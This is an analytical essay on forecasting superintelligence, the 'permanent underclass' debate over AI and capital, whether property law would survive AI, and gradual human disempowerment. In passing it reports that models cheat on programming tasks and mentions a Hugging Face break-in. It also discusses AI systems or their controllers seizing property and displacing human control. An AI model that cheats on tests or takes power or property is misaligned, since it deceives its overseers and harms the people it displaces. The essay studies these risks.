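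By the same analogy, people could get some simple things right about minds far beyond their own. Finney thought that Robin Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution might be an example. If many such minds compete, those that are good at getting and keeping resources will probably become more common, whatever else they think about.

In reply, Finney also defends the questions the public asks. A fly that lands on a web in a concert hall is still food, and the spider would gain nothing by listening to the orchestra instead. Likewise, whether people can feed their children after machines take over the work will still matter to them, even if it is a minor fact about the world as a whole.

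However, an insect's model works on people only where they resemble something that existed before them. A person with a net behaves much like any other large predator, so the butterfly's rule covers both. The butterfly has no rule for insecticide, or for a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. The spiders that attacked the tuning fork were also applying a rule that nearly always works. An insect can't know beforehand whether its old rules apply to something new.

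Finney's examples are also mostly success stories. Cockroaches and fleas are familiar because they did well around people, but insects that disappeared when people drained a marsh had models of the world too. Natural selection built the successful models over many generations by killing insects with worse ones. People cannot improve their expectations of superintelligence that way if it arrives only once.

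Later in the same discussion, Vinge retreated to claiming only that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, a claim Finney could probably have accepted. Vinge enjoyed speculating about what would follow, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and he ranked several possibilities by how likely he thought they were.

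### Whether intelligence is a ladder

Comparisons with insects often suggest that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with ants near the bottom, people some way up and superintelligence far above. Kelly, like Riemer and Peter, denies that such a scale exists. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including the squirrel, parrot, octopus and blue whale. Nobody has a measurement that would settle the order, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

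Two philosophers make the case more carefully. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. To turn this into one number, someone has to decide how much each goal counts, and equally sensible choices give different rankings. These invented scores show how:

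| | Memory for places | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 9 | 0 |
| Person | 4 | 9 |
| Superintelligence | 10 | 10 |

If memory for places counts for half the total, the person beats the squirrel 6.5 to 4.5. If it counts for more than about 64%, the squirrel wins. We can't tell from the scores which weighting is right.

But the imaginary superintelligence ranks first whatever the weights are, because it has the highest score in both columns. A real machine could also beat people at almost everything, even if intelligence has a thousand dimensions. The objection is therefore strongest against attempts to rank today's systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. On their account, neither a silly error nor a high IQ test score is enough to judge a system's general intelligence.

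Kelly goes further and predicts that no single machine will ever do everything better than people, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. He may be right, but this is a claim about engineering and doesn't follow from the absence of a ladder of intelligence. Parts of his essay are also out of date. In 2017 he found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, but METR's measurements of time horizons have since provided some.

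He also asks why anyone assumes that the upper limit of intelligence is far above us, when we might already be near it. Conitzer finds it implausible that we are near the limit, because humans appeared so recently. It would be quite a coincidence if evolution had reached the limit just when we are here to ask about it.

The spider analogy, unlike the comparison with ants far below us, doesn't depend on ranking minds on a single scale. A spider can detect movements far too small for a person to feel, but it still misses the music. Kelly's own view, that AI will have ways of thinking that exist nowhere in biology, may even make the future harder to foresee. He calls AI a kind of alien, and we might have a better chance of guessing what a faster version of ourselves would do.

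Another of Kelly's arguments weakens the analogy more. He thinks enthusiasts overrate what thinking alone can achieve. No machine could work out how human cells age just by reading published research, because someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living cells take time. If superintelligence changed the world slowly for reasons like this, people would have time to form new concepts, as they did with railways and telephones.

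### Reasoning about what nobody can picture

People differ from spiders mainly in that they can reason about things they cannot picture. Physicists predicted radio waves before anyone had deliberately produced them, and mathematicians prove theorems about seven-dimensional shapes. People can also suspect that their own concepts leave something out, as anyone who uses the spider analogy does. The argument therefore goes too far when it concludes that people, like the spider, will not notice.

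*Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. NASA's X-43, one of the fastest aircraft ever built, flew at about 3.3 kilometres a second, and light travels roughly 90,000 times as fast. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, so a better engineer than any human could presumably build a faster aircraft. One can predict this, and that the aircraft will not outrun light, without any idea of its design.

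The example is also limited because people already want faster aircraft. Arguments of this kind work well for quantities that people already measure, such as speed, lifespan or economic output, but they help little with things nobody has thought of measuring.

Conitzer doubts that people could learn to understand everything important, even with good teachers. He points to quantum physics, which is still unintuitive a century after its discovery. But physicists use quantum theory to make extremely accurate predictions despite this, so people might also be able to predict some of what a superintelligence does without an intuitive understanding of it.

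Understanding a new thing is also much easier than anticipating it. An intelligent person in 1820 could have learned the point of a telephone in an hour, if someone had brought one back from the future. Without that, the same person would probably never have wondered how telephones would change business or courtship. Human reasoning therefore gives people a good chance of making sense of a strange world once they are in it, perhaps with machines to explain it, but a much smaller chance of describing it beforehand.

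### Detailed pictures of the future

Detailed forecasts are unlikely to be entirely right, even without superintelligence. If a forecast contains ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. Details that fit together are not fully independent, so the true figure may be higher, but the whole forecast can't be more likely than its least likely detail. The spider analogy also suggests that even if all ten details came true, the forecast might leave out most of what people living in that future cared about.

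This applies to insiders too. They know more about the machines than other people do, but none of them has lived with superintelligence. In his essay on life after AGI, Dario Amodei predicts rapid progress in medicine, an end to poverty, world peace and an economy that probably no longer needs human work. People have wanted all but the last of these for centuries. *Mourning a life without AI* (2025) adds that Amodei kept the picture "tame" enough for readers to digest. If so, an outsider who reads the essay as a full forecast will expect too ordinary a future, even if every prediction in it is correct.

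A safer approach is to say how different the future will be without saying what it will look like. The newsletter essay *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* does this, trying only to set "a floor on how weird it will be". It argues that earlier labour-saving inventions are a poor guide to machines that can do every job. By analogy, a rocket that reaches 99% of orbital speed soon falls back to Earth, while a slightly more powerful one can explore the solar system. The argument could be wrong, but people can test it by watching which jobs machines learn to do.

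The spider analogy cannot replace such evidence, because it fits every strange future equally well. A spider would understand neither a lullaby nor a fire alarm, so its confusion does not show which one is playing. The analogy also cannot be used to determine whether property will survive. Someone who is certain that money will mean nothing after the Singularity is making a detailed prediction about what lies beyond Vinge's wall, just like someone who expects to live there on dividends.

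## The permanent underclass debate

Some people in the AI industry plan to live on dividends after AI has changed nearly everything else, and they worry that they have only a few years left to acquire the shares. They fear that otherwise they will join a "permanent underclass". On this view, AI and robots will soon do all work better and more cheaply than people can, so nobody will be able to earn a living by working, let alone get rich. People who already own capital, and their descendants, will live on what it produces, and everyone else will depend on welfare.

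This forecast is the clearest example of the continuity assumption because it combines extreme technology with today's property law. People who argue about it often treat two questions as one: whether machines that replace workers would make owners far richer than everyone else, and whether the owners would get to keep what they own.

The word "underclass" caught on in the United States in the 1960s as a name for factory workers whom automation had left behind. The phrase "permanent underclass" began as an inside joke in San Francisco, City Journal reports. In a popular meme, readers had some number of months "to escape the permanent underclass", based on their own forecast of when AI would automate almost all work. Executives then took up the idea. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that AI could leave people of lower intellectual ability in an underclass with very low wages or no work.

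### What AI workers believe and what they do about it

The fullest reporting on this belief comes from Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who used to work in the technology industry. In her New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) wrote that most people she knows in AI think "the median person is screwed". They expect AI to bring enormous growth, destroy millions of jobs, and move wealth and power to AI companies and people who already own capital. She heard this from engineers and investors, and from libertarians and leftists.

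Far fewer people hold the strict version, in which everyone's class position freezes for good. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Sun told the political scientist Rory Truex that the phrase is in many ways a meme and an exaggeration, and that she didn't want to present it as what most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe. But nearly everyone she knew in the industry expected more inequality and less chance of moving up. In off-the-record interviews, she asked researchers at the leading companies what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them had no idea, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

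Sun reports more than 50 interviews for *notes on AI, labor, and China*, but she did not run a survey, and many of the people she describes are her friends and contacts. Her sources were gloomier in private and "suddenly became optimists" when she turned on the microphone, so companies' public statements probably understate the worry. The worry may also be too strong. Sun thinks people in AI overestimate how easily AI will do to other jobs what it is doing to programming, where there is a vast amount of code to learn from and a computer can check whether the result works.

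The meme affects what people do, even when they are half joking. Sun often hears people in their twenties say they have to take a certain job to escape the permanent underclass. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people expect few chances to make money in the future, so some take AI jobs they find distasteful. Engineers at Anthropic talk about a future without work, but work 80-hour weeks and leave AI agents running overnight.

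Others are trying to change the outcome. In February several dozen AI employees and campaigners went to a fundraiser where the Democratic pollster David Shor explained how politicians could campaign on job losses. Anthropic's staff have promised billions of dollars to charities. In April OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies, though it would not name a bill it supported. In 2025 it had stopped capping investors' returns at 100 times their money.

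Amodei has gone further than most in imagining how employment might continue after companies no longer need workers. He wrote that it may be feasible to pay employees long after they stop providing economic value, and that Anthropic was considering what to do for its own.

### Why money might matter more after AGI

People who discuss AGI often say that money won't matter once it arrives. The opposite is more likely if AI replaces workers while property survives, because money could then buy things it can't buy now. (Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money.)

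Today, a rich person who wants something difficult done has to find talented people, recognise their talent and persuade them to help. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, but SpaceX, which started two years later with much less money, has far outdone it. An AI engineer, however, works for anyone who pays for the computers and has no artistic vision to protect, so anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of the best one. Prices would probably survive too, since even a very rich world has limited resources, and many separate buyers and sellers learn from prices what is scarce.

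The same change would close the usual route from poverty to wealth, which is being unusually good at something. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI from the first day, without looking for founders. Elections might not restore that route. The historian Walter Scheidel has argued that large falls in inequality nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague.

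People would not necessarily starve in this scenario. Suppose American billionaires, who own roughly $6 trillion, gave 1% of their wealth to the rest of the world. That would be $60 billion, or about $7.50 for each of eight billion people. If their wealth doubled 16 times, it would be 65,536 times as large, and the same 1% would give everyone on Earth about $500,000. At 3% growth a year, 16 doublings would take about 375 years. If wealth doubled every six months, 16 doublings would take eight years.

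The calculation works only if the extra wealth buys more of what people need, such as houses and medicine. A rise in share prices alone would not be enough. The calculation also does not show that the billionaires would give the money away, and people with no work to withhold would have little power to make them. The best case might resemble a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone would be comfortable, but the families of early OpenAI employees would have the highest status.

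### How capital substitutes for labour

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worked out the economics in *Capital in the 22nd Century* in December 2025. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, each one earns less for its owner and workers' hands become more valuable.

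They compare this with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that they earn less in total.

What matters is how fast the return on capital falls as people accumulate more of it. Suppose the amount of capital per worker doubles. If the return on each unit of capital, compared with wages, falls by more than half, capital's share of national income shrinks. Economists then call capital and labour *gross complements*. If the return falls by less than half, capital's share grows, and the two are *gross substitutes*. These invented figures start with capital earning 30% of income:

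| | Return compared with wages, after each doubling | Capital's share after one doubling | Capital's share after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross complements | 40% of its previous level | 26% | 4% |
| Gross substitutes | 80% of its previous level | 41% | 98% |

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Robots that could do any job would reverse this, because a new robot doesn't need a worker to operate it. Forethought's follow-up essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, adds that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of automation once the automation is advanced enough.

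Pay can rise even as workers' share of income falls. If their share fell from 60% to 1% while the economy grew 100-fold, total wages would still rise by two-thirds. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high, but they are concerned about how far owners would pull ahead of workers.

They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. For ownership of shares it is about 0.9 or more, since the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1%. In a fully automated economy, the coefficient for incomes might be around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Many poorer people do own some capital, but much of it is the house they live in, and an ordinary house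 doesn't help to build robots.

Trammell and Patel conclude that without a steep worldwide tax on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to those heirs who save the most. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates their claim that labour's share will fall to zero from their claim that a global tax on capital is essentially the only remedy. The second claim is easier to doubt, because Trammell and Patel themselves say that a tax on spending could also even out what people have after tax, although it would leave ownership just as concentrated.

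### Who would enforce an owner's claim

All these calculations are based on the assumption that property rights will still be enforced. A retired programmer in 2045 might live on dividends from a company that machines run. If the machines don't send her the money, she can collect it only if a court rules in her favour and somebody enforces the ruling.

Today, people carry out each of these steps, and most of them have savings and property to protect. The state also needs owners and workers, because they produce what it taxes. If machines run the company, the court and the police, the programmer supplies nothing anyone needs. She will be paid only if the state chooses to honour her claim and the machines obey the state.

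Patel has since stated this premise openly in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, writing that once AI outcompetes people economically, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. This applies to welfare as well as shares, since a government can pay everyone an income only if it can tax the machines or their owners.

### Whether the rich would escape

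Fernando Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that owners would lose their property soon after workers lost their jobs. He pictures a pyramid with machines at the base, doing all the work, and the state at the top, enforcing property rights. The owners are a thin layer in between, and neither the machines nor the state needs them.

In a war, the state might want the owners' factories. The owners would go to court, and the state would take their shares. Seizing property today usually reduces output, because people work and invest less when they expect to lose the proceeds. An obedient AI would keep working after the seizure, and the same machines would make the same missiles.

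Borretti expects the officials to lose power next. People are slow and need sleep, so in a conflict the state that left more decisions to machines would have the advantage, and eventually neither billionaires nor presidents would control anything.

His strongest point is about incentives, because if it is right, states would lose their most practical reason to respect property. But he admits that the argument depends on the rich having little political power, and there is evidence against that. Sun reports that a political fund, partly financed by OpenAI's president, spent more than $2 million on advertisements against a congressional candidate who had introduced safety rules for AI. Many officials also own shares, which they would lose in an expropriation.

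Other critics use Roman history to argue more narrowly that an elite can create a lasting underclass without staying above it. Rich senators used slaves to undercut small farmers and bought up their land, and later emperors tied many farm workers to the land. This produced something close to a permanent underclass, but the senators lost power to the soldiers they relied on for protection. By the eighth century, military and church hierarchies ruled most of what had been the western empire.

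On one account, the owners of AI might subdue everyone else and then lose power to whoever controlled the machines used for policing. A small group with the best AI would have good reason to seize rival owners' wealth before those rivals could use it. The dictator Sulla did this in Rome, where a rich man on the wrong side could be killed. An underclass may well form, but today's rich are unlikely to keep control of it, so their wealth offers them little protection.

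The Roman example is more convincing as a theory of power than as financial advice. The senatorial class took centuries to disappear, and a family could enjoy an estate for generations before then. Someone who wants security for one lifetime might accept those odds, unless AI makes the process much faster.

Scott Alexander thinks the well-off people who spread the meme are worrying about the wrong thing. His Astral Codex Ten blog post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes futures in which a few oligarchs own everything as a "tiny shoreline" between a vast ocean of futures in which everyone dies and a continent of futures in which everyone has plenty. He argues that his readers would be fine even on the shoreline, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth and they could expect at least a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

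Many readers took the joke badly, and Alexander restated the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold and the stock market grows with it, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings would stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistributed 1% of all wealth, because 1% of an economy 100 times as large would equal today's entire economy. American governments already redistribute about 25% of income, and charities about 2%. He recommends having some savings, then doing something more worthwhile than trying to turn a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one.

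The arithmetic is reassuring for the people he was addressing, but 42% of Americans own no shares, according to Trammell and Patel, and about a quarter have no wealth. People in poor countries cannot vote on how America spends its taxes. The gift of a moon also relies on the hidden premise twice, because someone has to protect the billionaire's title to the galaxy and then the recipient's title to the moon.

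A comfortable income is also less secure when nobody has to pay it. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that workers today can refuse offers that are too low. After AGI, politics alone would set their income, and a government could halve the payments of people whose opinions it disliked.

These critics predict different outcomes. Borretti expects every human owner to lose. The Roman argument is that a new group will rule, and that group might be human. Alexander thinks present owners may well keep their property, and that almost everyone else could still live better than they do now.

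Another reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to the permanent underclass meme. The reader argued that citizens can vote themselves an income if the present political order survives, and asked why anyone would respect existing property if it doesn't.

The dilemma is good but slightly incomplete. Britain protected property for centuries while most adults could not vote, so courts can go on serving owners under a government that ignores everyone else. The fear of a permanent underclass is therefore coherent, but it requires this combination to last, with owners keeping their power over the state after they stop being useful to it and voters losing theirs.

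### Reasons the law might hold

Legal systems have outlasted great upheavals. France's civil code dates from 1804 and, though much amended, is still in force after two emperors, several kings, a German occupation and four new republics. This makes it less absurd to expect some of today's law to survive AI.

A legal system can survive an upheaval even when most owners lose their land. After 1066, William the Conqueror kept much of English law and many of the English courts, but within twenty years Normans and their allies held nearly all the land. Also, when laws survived in France, the country still needed its people to work and fight.

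The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are entries in government databases and hold only while someone powerful enforces them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they could. A superintelligence would have a far greater advantage over the shareholders of the company that made it than the Spanish had over the Aztecs.

Alexander replied in the comments that the AI might just follow its instructions. Companies now train their models to follow a written specification, and he expects it to keep requiring them to serve users well and obey national law. Anyone who wanted to make the models personally loyal to a chief executive instead would have to get past the safety staff, the shareholders and the government. If superintelligence arrives soon after AI that behaves like a good remote employee, there may be no time to design anything else, and the old order could continue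 largely by default.

Others in the discussion objected that models cheat on programming tasks, so the models have evidently not absorbed the rules they already have. The break-in at Hugging Face later in 2026 supports their objection. Alexander agreed that current models are not fully aligned, and said he meant that the same approach might eventually succeed.

Even a perfectly law-abiding AI would only refrain from taking owners' property illegally itself; it would not protect them from others. In Borretti's story, the legislature could pass a law transferring the shares to the state, and the AI could then legally help take them.

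Another reply does not depend on AI systems being obedient. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property so that they would have something to lose. He argues that taking human property would set a precedent, leaving each AI to worry that "he may be next". In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan (2026), he added that companies would have a stronger commercial reason to align AI systems if those systems could demand wages.

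Robin Hanson compares future humans to retirees. As RNWY summarises his argument, people would have few skills left to sell, so they would mostly need AI systems to be law-abiding enough to respect their savings. If AI systems used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, humans could prosper under it for a long time.

Retirees are an encouraging example because they mostly keep their savings despite being weaker than the workers who support them. But workers expect to grow old themselves, and many love someone who is already old. An AI would have neither reason to protect people's property. *On Owning Galaxies* also points out that AI systems could respect one another's property and still ignore ours. People, for example, do not treat the territory that dogs mark as belonging to the dogs. The argument from shared law is therefore a much stronger reason to build institutions that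 AI systems would want to keep than to expect such institutions to appear.

Humans might also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could slowly lose control to AI. One of its co-authors, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero because AI systems would understand new kinds of investment better than people could, and human owners would keep making bad trades. Investors usually protect themselves against cleverer investors by spreading their money across the whole stock market, but this fails if the most valuable new assets are not on the market.

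### The years in between

People can disagree about who will own galaxies and still expect a hard decade. Alexander objects to the word "permanent", but he concedes that workers in the first industries affected may have a very bad time before the economy grows enough to help them. He accepts that very many people might suffer, and for longer than their savings last. That risk is a much better reason to save than the hope of joining an eternal aristocracy, because saving against it requires only that money keep its value for a few more years.

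Sun is also more worried about the next few years than about the distant future, which she says she has no clue about. She quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who says that economists acknowledge short-run problems but rarely add that "the short run can be a lifetime". When cheap Chinese imports closed American factories, the country as a whole got richer, but many of the towns that lost factories did not recover. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House adviser, told Sun that AI could do in two years what the imports took several years to do.

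Some executives, including Sam Altman, say they will build tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Sun doubts that companies can choose one or the other, because the same image generator may help a senior designer try out ideas for a new brand and replace the junior designer who used to draw pictures for the company blog.

Economists disagree about how AI will eventually affect jobs. David Autor expects new industries to create work that nobody can imagine now, just as air travel created the job of flight attendant. Anton Korinek thinks no job is safe in the long run if AI outperforms people at everything. Sun reports that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass.

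### What ordinary workers fear

Ordinary workers share the debate's central fear that employers will stop needing them and they will lose their bargaining power. In polling that Shor presented at the February fundraiser, 72% of American voters were concerned that AI would drive down wages for people like them, and 79% worried that the government had no plan to protect workers.

College graduates are now more pessimistic about finding a good job than people without a degree. In a January 2026 Gallup poll reported by Axios, 27% of graduates thought it was a good time to find a quality job, compared with 44% of those without a degree. That was the widest gap since 2001. Until 2024, people with more advanced degrees had been more optimistic.

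The two groups differ in what they stand to lose. Tech Brew's *Two Silicon Valleys* describes San Francisco technology workers who earn $180,000 a year and feel insecure beside colleagues with shares in AI companies. That salary puts a household in roughly the top fifth of the country. When Sun's essay spread on Instagram, one of the most common replies was that America already has an underclass. Many of the people who said this probably had no fortune to protect and no realistic chance of a job at Anthropic. In China, a former delivery courier told Sun that his colleagues were under too much pressure to earn a living to think about AI.

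Insiders and outsiders also want different remedies. Many AI researchers like the idea of a universal basic income and unlimited leisure, while Shor found that American voters dislike a basic income but are open to a federal job guarantee. A job gives people a purpose and labor they can withhold, whereas a basic income leaves them dependent on whoever pays it. But if machines did everything better, a guaranteed job might amount to welfare, and workers could gain little by striking.

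Workers had more power in earlier waves of automation. Sun points out that many American factories in the twentieth century had unions, which could demand higher wages and safer conditions in return for accepting new machines. Most office workers today have nobody to negotiate for them. She thinks this is one reason anger about AI comes out in protests and occasionally in violence. In April someone tried to firebomb Altman's house.

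Voters who want a jobs guarantee also make the continuity assumption, since they need a government that can still make the owners of the machines pay. They may be safer assuming it for the next ten years than shareholders are assuming it forever. Some owners have noticed that they depend on everyone else's patience. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said in March that he would tell his peers in private that "none of us are going to make any money when the country blows up". His warning assumes that angry workers can still threaten the owners, which may no longer be true once machines do the policing.

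## How much the social order would change

Workers can threaten owners only while owners need or fear them. Whether workers keep that power depends on how much else AI changes, and three works from 2025 differ widely on that. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects superintelligence but also a daily life that people today would recognise. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how economies, governments and cultures could stop serving people even if no AI rebels. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, slowly enough for society to adapt.

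### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman (2025) wrote in "The Gentle Singularity", a post on his blog, that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He thought systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, which they did. He also thought robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots could then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to make more.

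In the same post, people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman doesn't claim that little will change. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and says the 2030s will probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before" in some important ways. But he leaves most of today's institutions in place, usually without explaining why they would last:

| Institution | What Altman expects | His reason for expecting it to last |
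|---|---|---|
| Family and leisure | People love their families, play games and make things | None |
| Jobs | Many disappear, and people find new things to do | This happened after the industrial revolution, and people care about people more than machines |
| Markets | Intelligence costs little more than electricity, and everyone gets "better stuff" | None for why everyone will have money to spend |
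| Companies and countries | They still exist, and none should control too much superintelligence | None |
| Government | It governs well, and society sets broad limits on AI | None for why governments would stay in charge |
| The social contract | It changes gradually, through new policies | A much richer world can consider policies it couldn't before |

The post doesn't mention courts, elections or who will own the robots.

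Altman's best argument is that people are "hard-wired to care about other people". If so, they may keep paying for human teachers, performers and companions even when machines are better and cheaper. Even a small preference for humans could support high wages, because a small share of a vastly larger economy can exceed everything people earn today. But the people with the money would have to keep this preference, and they might spend all of that money on a few celebrities.

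He also points out that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us. The farmer would be wrong, though, because someone pays for today's jobs and would miss the work if it stopped. The comparison doesn't explain who would pay for human work that a machine does better.

Altman's other argument is that people get used to things. Someone in 2020 would have found the AI of 2025 incredible, but people who lived through those five years found them fairly ordinary. This is good evidence about how the change will feel, but much weaker evidence about which institutions will survive, since people can also get used to having no power.

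Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his views but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when Mowshowitz thinks that by default it won't be. Outsiders have been ruder. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said that Altman's statements often read like a teenager's first science fiction novel, and summarized his thesis as AI being "all upside". That summary is unfair, because Altman mentions the lost jobs and says people must solve the alignment problem first.

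### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why today's institutions treat people as well as they do. Their answer is that the institutions need people, and that AI could gradually remove the need:

1. Companies pay people and try to please them because they need workers and customers.
2. Governments protect and educate people because they need taxes, soldiers, officials and a certain amount of consent.
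3. Most cultures help people stay alive and able to work, because groups with ruinous customs lost out to groups with better ones.
4. AI takes over these roles one at a time. It does the jobs, runs the offices, fights the wars, and produces the news and entertainment that compete for people's attention. Nobody has to plan this, because a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't.
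5. As each system comes to need people less, it has less reason to serve them.
6. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend more on lobbying, a government that lives on their taxes has less reason to restrain them, and AI-made media can persuade voters that all this is progress.

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough, because this scenario could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. They consider human extinction a plausible result, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

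David Duvenaud, a co-author, explained the historical part of the argument on a podcast with Wiblin, saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". For most of history, he said, ordinary people had almost no control over their governments. Liberal democracy spread around the time of the industrial revolution, when countries that educated their citizens and gave them some power built richer economies and stronger armies.

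This argument is too optimistic about the past. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved but treated them terribly. Being needed protects people only if they can also refuse to work, leave or fight back. The argument still applies to today's democracies, where people can do all of these things but would achieve nothing by refusing to work if nobody wanted their work.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks unemployment and extinction from AI are basically the same issue, because the usual argument for extinction also begins with AI that does everything better than people. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), she objects to treating unemployment as a realistic worry and extinction as science fiction, as many people do. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one way that job losses could lead to deaths without a robot uprising.

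### A state that lives on AI taxes

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, mostly from wages and from what workers buy. AI then triples the size of the economy, and most of the tax now comes from the companies that run the AI. The figures are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from workers | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Tax from companies | $20 billion | $190 billion |
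| Total | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Tax lost if a tenth of workers stop work for a year | $8 billion (8% of the total) | $1 billion (0.5%) |
| Extra tax each year from schooling that raises wages by 2% | $1.6 billion | $0.2 billion |

Schooling that costs $1 billion a year would once have paid for itself but would now lose money. A large strike used to be a crisis for the finance minister, who could now ignore it. But if one AI company pays a quarter of all company tax, its threat to move abroad would put $47.5 billion at risk, nearly a quarter of the budget.

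The government can still look after everyone, since it has twice as much money as before and citizens can still vote. But it has lost a reason to do so that didn't depend on kindness or elections.

The government's budget may also be under more pressure than the table suggests. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses a model of European Union countries in which automation raises both output and tax revenue, but revenue grows more slowly. It cites Casas and Torres, who found that at existing tax rates, receipts fall as a share of output because machines replace workers, who bear much of the tax. If people also expect better public services as the economy grows, the extra revenue does not ease the pressure. In the example, services that grew as fast as the economy would cost $300 billion, leaving the government $100 billion short. It could not meet everyone's expectations, and people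 without jobs would have the least bargaining power.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares the future with "rentier states" such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments get most of their money from oil rather than from what their citizens earn. It claims that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in how the country is run. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose political power than that they would become poor.

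Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes workers. This fits the advice in *Position* to pass taxes on AI before governments lose their incentive to care.

Duvenaud expects the next stage to be a conflict over protest. Governments can tolerate people who block roads because most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of adults had nothing else to do, and had AI to help them organise, he thinks the state would have to restrict their freedom or collapse. Wiblin saw some tension in the idea that people would lose their power because they had become so good at using it, and Duvenaud confirmed that he meant this.

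He also thinks a basic income could turn citizens against one another. People who create their own wealth lose little when a neighbour succeeds, but people who all live on a fixed fund are like "baby birds cheeping", because whatever one gets leaves less for the others. He admits that they might instead work together to make the fund bigger.

### Whether everyone would lose power

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their power but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because they are easy to copy, and people could tax anything they earned above that.

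The people who lead the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would also be hard to disempower by accident. There are only a few dozen of them. With well-aligned AI, they would have honest advisers to warn them before they lost control, and they could probably agree on how to avoid it. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

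This is an important correction to the theory, but it would reassure very few people. An unemployed nurse has lost her influence whether machines or a small group of owners make the decisions. The difference matters more for the remedy. Spreading ownership and limiting owners' political power might work if the danger is a small group of owners, but would not be enough if competition would force any owner to hand control to machines.

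Duvenaud answers the point about ownership by citing the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution, but most of the new wealth that followed went to other people. Similarly, kings once owned nearly everything and became figureheads. Both examples show that owners can lose control without anyone planning it. However, these owners lost it to other people, and many of them stayed comfortable for generations. Duvenaud concedes that he can't decisively rule out people living on a small share of the machines' output forever, if the machines or their managers respect property.

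He expects the early years to be pleasant, with cheap goods and excellent services. The danger comes later, once the machine economy has doubled many times and land or energy is scarce again. A family living on an acre might then look criminally selfish, because the same sunlight could power millions of digital minds that seem to deserve it more.

The critic also expects people to keep control of culture, because they will still choose what to watch and have the money to pay for it. If some AI products ruin lives, the critic expects others to notice and copy those who are doing well. This probably works for obvious harms, though it can be slow. Cigarettes were visibly killing people for decades before most smokers in rich countries quit.

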